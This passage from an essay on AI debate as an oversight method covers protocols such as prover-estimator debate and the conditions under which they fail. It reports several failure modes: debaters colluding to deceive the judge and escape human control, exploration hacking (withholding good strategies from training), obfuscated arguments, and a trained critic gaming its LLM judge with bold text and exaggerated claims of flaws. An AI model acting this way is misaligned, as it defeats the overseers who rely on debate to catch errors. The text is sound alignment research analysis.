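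Whenever Alice's total is false, at least one of the two smaller totals must be false, so Bob always has something to challenge. The judge only has to add a few numbers and test one of them. Doubling the range adds just one round, so a debate about the first 2<sup>100</sup> numbers would take 100 rounds. But the debaters would need to know the correct counts, which could take impossibly long to work out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also use halving in one version of their protocol, but they limit it to calculations that an honest debater can carry out.

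In both the halving games and the BUR rule, the opponent chooses what to attack. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) drops this feature because a dishonest debater can split an easy problem into parts that are too hard for anyone to check. In its protocol, one debater divides the problem into smaller claims, the other estimates how likely each is to be true, and the first uses those estimates to choose which claim to debate further. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) introduces a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, with a stronger, worst-case guarantee that holds however the opponent plays.

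## Which assumptions does the result need, and do AI debaters meet them?

In Lipman's proof, the objector must want to correct the observer, know which item of evidence will do so, be able to show it, and show it when he has the chance. The observer must read the evidence correctly. AI debaters and their judges may fall short on each of these points.

### When both debaters want the same falsehood

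Suppose faulty wiring, a heater or a worker's cigarette started a factory fire. The wiring firm and the heater firm both know the cause, and each can show an investigator one document that rules out one false explanation of the firm's choice. Each firm would rather she blamed the other firm than itself, but both would most like her to blame the worker, because a finding against either firm would bring stricter rules for both.

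Suppose the wiring was at fault. The wiring firm blames the worker and shows a document that clears the heater. This meets the burden of proof, since the same document would exist if the worker had started the fire. The heater firm could clear the worker and blame the wiring, but it prefers that the worker be blamed, so it stays silent. The investigator wrongly blames the worker. This happens even though refutability holds and the firms disagree about some conclusions, because both prefer blaming the worker to blaming the wiring. If the worker also gets a turn and has the same documents, the preferences conflict for every pair of conclusions and the theorem applies again.

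In AI debate, the zero-sum reward is meant to rule out shared interests like this one. But a system trained on a reward may end up pursuing something else, and two copies of the same system could easily share other goals.

A judge who relies on the debaters' rivalry is especially exposed to collusion. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020), in *Writeup*, reported on debates between people at OpenAI. They told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, and so to accept anything both debaters agreed on. They argued that what the judge does when both debaters lie doesn't change the best way to play. That is true if both debaters are trying to win, but if they are colluding, the judge accepts whatever lie they share.

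In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline how a developer might one day argue that a debate-trained AI researcher won't sabotage its work. Their main worry about debaters who hold back is *exploration hacking*, in which a system avoids trying strategies that training would reward, so that training never reinforces them. For example, a debater might never use a certain good counterargument, because it doesn't want people to know about it.

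When AISI posted the work on a forum, a commenter suggested that the debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge and escape human control. One of the team replied that a debater who deliberately doesn't point out a flaw gives up reward, because pointing it out would have scored better. If developers could verify that no untried strategy would earn much more, they would have some evidence against collusion. Buhl and colleagues call this kind of assurance an exploration guarantee. One of their ideas is to freeze one debater and keep training the other against it, to see whether the frozen debater's reward falls. They don't yet know how to get robust guarantees, which they call a major gap.

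A critic in the AISI discussion doubted that the gap could be closed in general. An AI system might know something, such as a long password, that a judge could check at once but that training would never find by trial and error. Ruling this out would require a way to make the system reveal anything it knows that people can verify, and the critic thought that finding one was most of the difficulty of alignment. The objection is strongest for flaws that are hard to find, since an opponent with more training might well discover an ordinary mistake that its predecessor had been hiding.

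Developers could also begin debate training with systems that don't yet collude, and rely on the competition between debaters to keep them from starting. Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), and accept that systems which are already somewhat misaligned could easily collude.

### When one message can't show enough

Suppose heat, damp or both spoiled a cargo. A temperature record, p, exists if and only if heat did some of the damage, and a moisture record, q, exists if and only if damp did. Let s be the state in which both caused damage, t the state in which only heat did, and u the state in which only damp did. The sets of available records are then M(s) = {p, q}, M(t) = {p} and M(u) = {q}.

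If each message holds only one item, nobody can meet the burden of proof for s, as with the house and the car.

An arbitrator can then reach the wrong conclusion even though the debaters' preferences conflict. Suppose the true state is s, the conclusion the shipper most wants her to reach and the carrier least wants. Each sends one message, and the shipper goes first. If he shows the temperature record, the carrier shows it again, and the arbitrator has seen only evidence that would also exist if heat alone had done the damage. If the shipper shows the moisture record, the carrier repeats that one. A different inference rule wouldn't help, because the carrier can always reply as he would if there had been a single cause. If the carrier went first, the shipper could add the missing record, but an arbitrator who doesn't know what the parties want doesn't know which order to choose.

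Full reports solve this problem too, since a single message with both records proves s.

Debates that narrow to one small claim can run into a similar difficulty. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe dishonest debaters who made several claims that were each correct but misleading together. An honest opponent who had to dispute one claim had no false claim to choose. To address this, Barnes and Christiano added a question to each round about which answer the claims supported, so that the opponent could dispute the overall implication.

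### When nobody can find the flaw

Lipman and Seppi's debaters know the state and what every item of evidence proves. A debater with limited computing power may know that a conclusion is false without knowing which step of the argument for it is wrong.

This happened in one of the experiments that Barnes and colleagues describe. Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about whether two pipes squirt water equally far. She was confident that they would without friction, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, that one pipe squirts farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but couldn't say where.

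Barnes and Christiano call such cases *obfuscated arguments*. The argument is long, a few of its steps are wrong, and neither debater knows which. Their example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is known not to be prime but has never been publicly factored. In a slightly tidied version of the example, the dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. He splits the range from 2 to its square root at some point X, and says the range contains no factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which, here and at every later split, could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would fool a judge, because the argument looks so unlike an honest one.

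Barnes and Christiano's general recipe for a dishonest argument is harder to spot. The dishonest debater picks a relevant claim that is probably true if his answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if his answer is wrong. He argues that the claim is true and that it supports his answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After many rounds, he is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything. They thought they could build such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying.

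Under the "believe unless refuted" rule, an obfuscated argument wins because nobody refutes it. If the judge instead lets the opponent win by saying there must be a mistake somewhere, a dishonest opponent can say the same about a long, correct argument. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument whose individual steps almost always pass a check.

Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making one debater write out the whole argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* tries to keep the efficiency of zooming in. After Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for the smaller claims, Alice, the prover, must say which probability is wrong and in which direction. In the RSA example, Bob could call each half of the range 50% likely to be free of factors. Alice knows no better than he does where the factor is, so she can't reliably say which probability is too low,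 and she loses. Bob wins without finding the flaw, and he needs computing power comparable to hers.

An honest prover needs her argument to be *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't much affect the probability of the main one. Even a correct argument can fail this test. Suppose Alice's argument has 100 independent steps, all of them necessary. If Bob gives each step a 99% chance of being true, the conclusion gets a probability of only about 37%, even though each of his estimates is off by just one percentage point. Alice needs to find only one stable way of dividing the problem, but if there is none, she loses even when she is right. Instability therefore makes the protocol less useful but doesn't let false arguments win. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability.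 The protection against dishonest provers also holds only on average over many questions, and only if Bob has adapted to the particular Alice he faces.

The October 2026 protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* removes these last two restrictions. Bob either chooses one of Alice's smaller claims to debate or shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses.

Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is actually false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 are wrong. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a one in four chance of catching a lie. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error could reverse the result, and a random check might have only a one in 50 chance of finding it. Bob can then object that the argument is too sensitive.

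Alice may have to defend the chosen paper with further claims, which may themselves need defending, and so on for several levels. If the chance of following a lie is 1/ρ at each of d levels, Bob reaches a false claim at the bottom with probability at least 1/ρ<sup>d</sup>. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is one in 64, so about 300 repetitions would catch a lie 99% of the time. Checking everything would mean judging 99<sup>3</sup>, or 970,299, claims.

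*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, consulting it without exploiting how it works. This fits Barnes and Christiano's 2020 conclusion that judges can trust only arguments small or robust enough for random checks to find the flaws. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by such arguments. If they are right, both protocols are safe but will often reject true answers. Buhl and colleagues say that whether instability is a problem in practice still needs to be tested.

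### When the judge misreads the evidence

In Lipman's proof, the objector's correction is final because nobody can refute the truth. But it is final only if the observer knows what each item of evidence rules out. Suppose the investigator has correctly blamed the wiring, and the wiring firm then shows her a genuine fire safety certificate that would exist whatever caused the fire. If she thinks the certificate rules out the wiring, the firm has overturned a correct conclusion without any false evidence.

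A small experiment in 2026 produced mistakes of this sort. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-length descriptions of three fictional continents and 106 questions about them, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, read the relevant description and argued for opposite answers, making three statements each. The judge saw the debate but not the description. It could ask another copy of the model, which had the description, a limited number of factual questions. The possible replies were "yes", "no" and "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

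| Fact checks allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

Most of these figures come from 318 debates, in which two fact checks raised the larger judge's errors from 6 to 30. In about 60% of the cases where checking misled this judge, the honest debater had said something true or roughly true and the checker answered "no". For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that a penalty was paid "without dispute". The text recorded the payment and didn't mention a dispute, so the checker should have answered "not addressed" instead of "no". In about 80% of the cases where checking misled the smaller judge, the judge checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then trusted the rest of the argument.

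The perfect score with 20 checks comes from only 39 debates. A judge who was wrong 5% of the time would get 39 right in a row about one time in seven. Nobody had trained the debaters to win, either. And a judge with no information about these worlds was right 98% of the time, which suggests the wrong answers were often easy to recognise. So the experiment is good evidence that a little checking can mislead a judge, but weak evidence about how much checking is enough.

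Training can make misreading worse, because it rewards debaters for finding what the judge gets wrong. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report training runs at Google DeepMind on competition mathematics, in which Alice proposed a solution, Bob criticised it and a language model judged. When Alice trained without Bob, her rewards kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. Adding Bob closed about 45% of the gap between her peak accuracy without him and her accuracy when trained on the correct answers. But Bob also learned to write in bold and capitals and to insist that solutions contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. Accuracy collapsed in preliminary runs that didn't limit the length of his criticism.

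A more capable judge may help. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate improved on advice from a single AI system arguing one side, but only when the judge was above a certain level of ability (*When does debate help a weak judge?*, 2026).

Judges also have to handle ambiguous language. Barnes and colleagues used a physics question about a floating iceberg with an air bubble inside. The dishonest debater could use "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one step and the ice plus the air in another, so that each step looked correct by itself. Cross-examination helps because the opponent can ask an earlier copy of the debater which meaning it intended, and that copy has to answer without access to the later arguments that would show which meaning is convenient.

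People make mistakes with partial evidence too. *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2020) reports an experiment in which a sender knew two numbers from 1 to 9 and wanted a receiver to accept an offer. The receiver earned more from accepting than from rejecting only if the numbers added up to at least 11. The sender made a claim about both numbers, but the receiver saw only one of them. In one version of the game the receiver chose which number to see, and in the other the sender chose. In theory, the receiver could do best by accepting whenever at least one number was 7 or more, which gives the right decision for 66 of the 81 possible pairs.

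Senders who controlled the choice usually showed their higher number and exaggerated the lower one. Receivers responded sensibly but inconsistently, and earned less than the theoretical best in both versions. There was only one sender, so the experiment can't show whether competition would have made up for the receivers' mistakes. The receivers' task would have been much easier with a rival sender who wanted the offer rejected and could reveal the true value of the exaggerated number.

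### When training doesn't reach equilibrium

Suppose the worker in the fire case has a document that clears him but uses his turn to present the one that clears the heater. The false claim against him then stands. He could have done better, so this isn't an equilibrium, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

Buhl and colleagues' first key claim is that training has brought the debaters close to equilibrium. They admit that the evidence for this is weak. Efficient methods for finding an equilibrium exist for games small enough to list every strategy in a table, but debates between language models are far too large for that. Training could also settle on strategies that no small change improves, even though much better ones exist.

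Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train prover-estimator debate with small language models on multiple-choice questions about long passages. The prover defended the claim that a given answer was correct, and when the debate reached a simple enough claim, stronger models judged whether it was true. Both debaters started from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and trained for up to 100 rounds. Only the prover learned by reinforcement, with an update every five rounds. The estimator learned directly from the stronger models' verdicts.

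Neither the estimator nor the prover improved much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. A measure of how far the prover had moved from its starting point remained almost flat, so the prover had hardly learned anything. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the smaller claims had little to do with the original one, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it had the passage.

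Guan and Hou say this doesn't refute the protocol, but they describe the failure as structural and not a matter of scale. Their experiment can't establish that it's structural, because the models were small, the debates were shallow, and the stronger models' verdicts were noisy. The prover also barely changed, so its behavior is weak evidence of what a well-trained one would do. They didn't test obfuscated arguments, the problem the protocol was designed to solve. For future work, they suggest making the verdicts reliable and training the estimator alone before training the two debaters together.

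The October 2026 protocol might also be easier to train than prover-estimator debate, where Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, so he has to keep adapting as she learns. In the October protocol, he can choose which claim to check by following a fixed rule that works whatever she has learned. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* argues that this should make training more stable.
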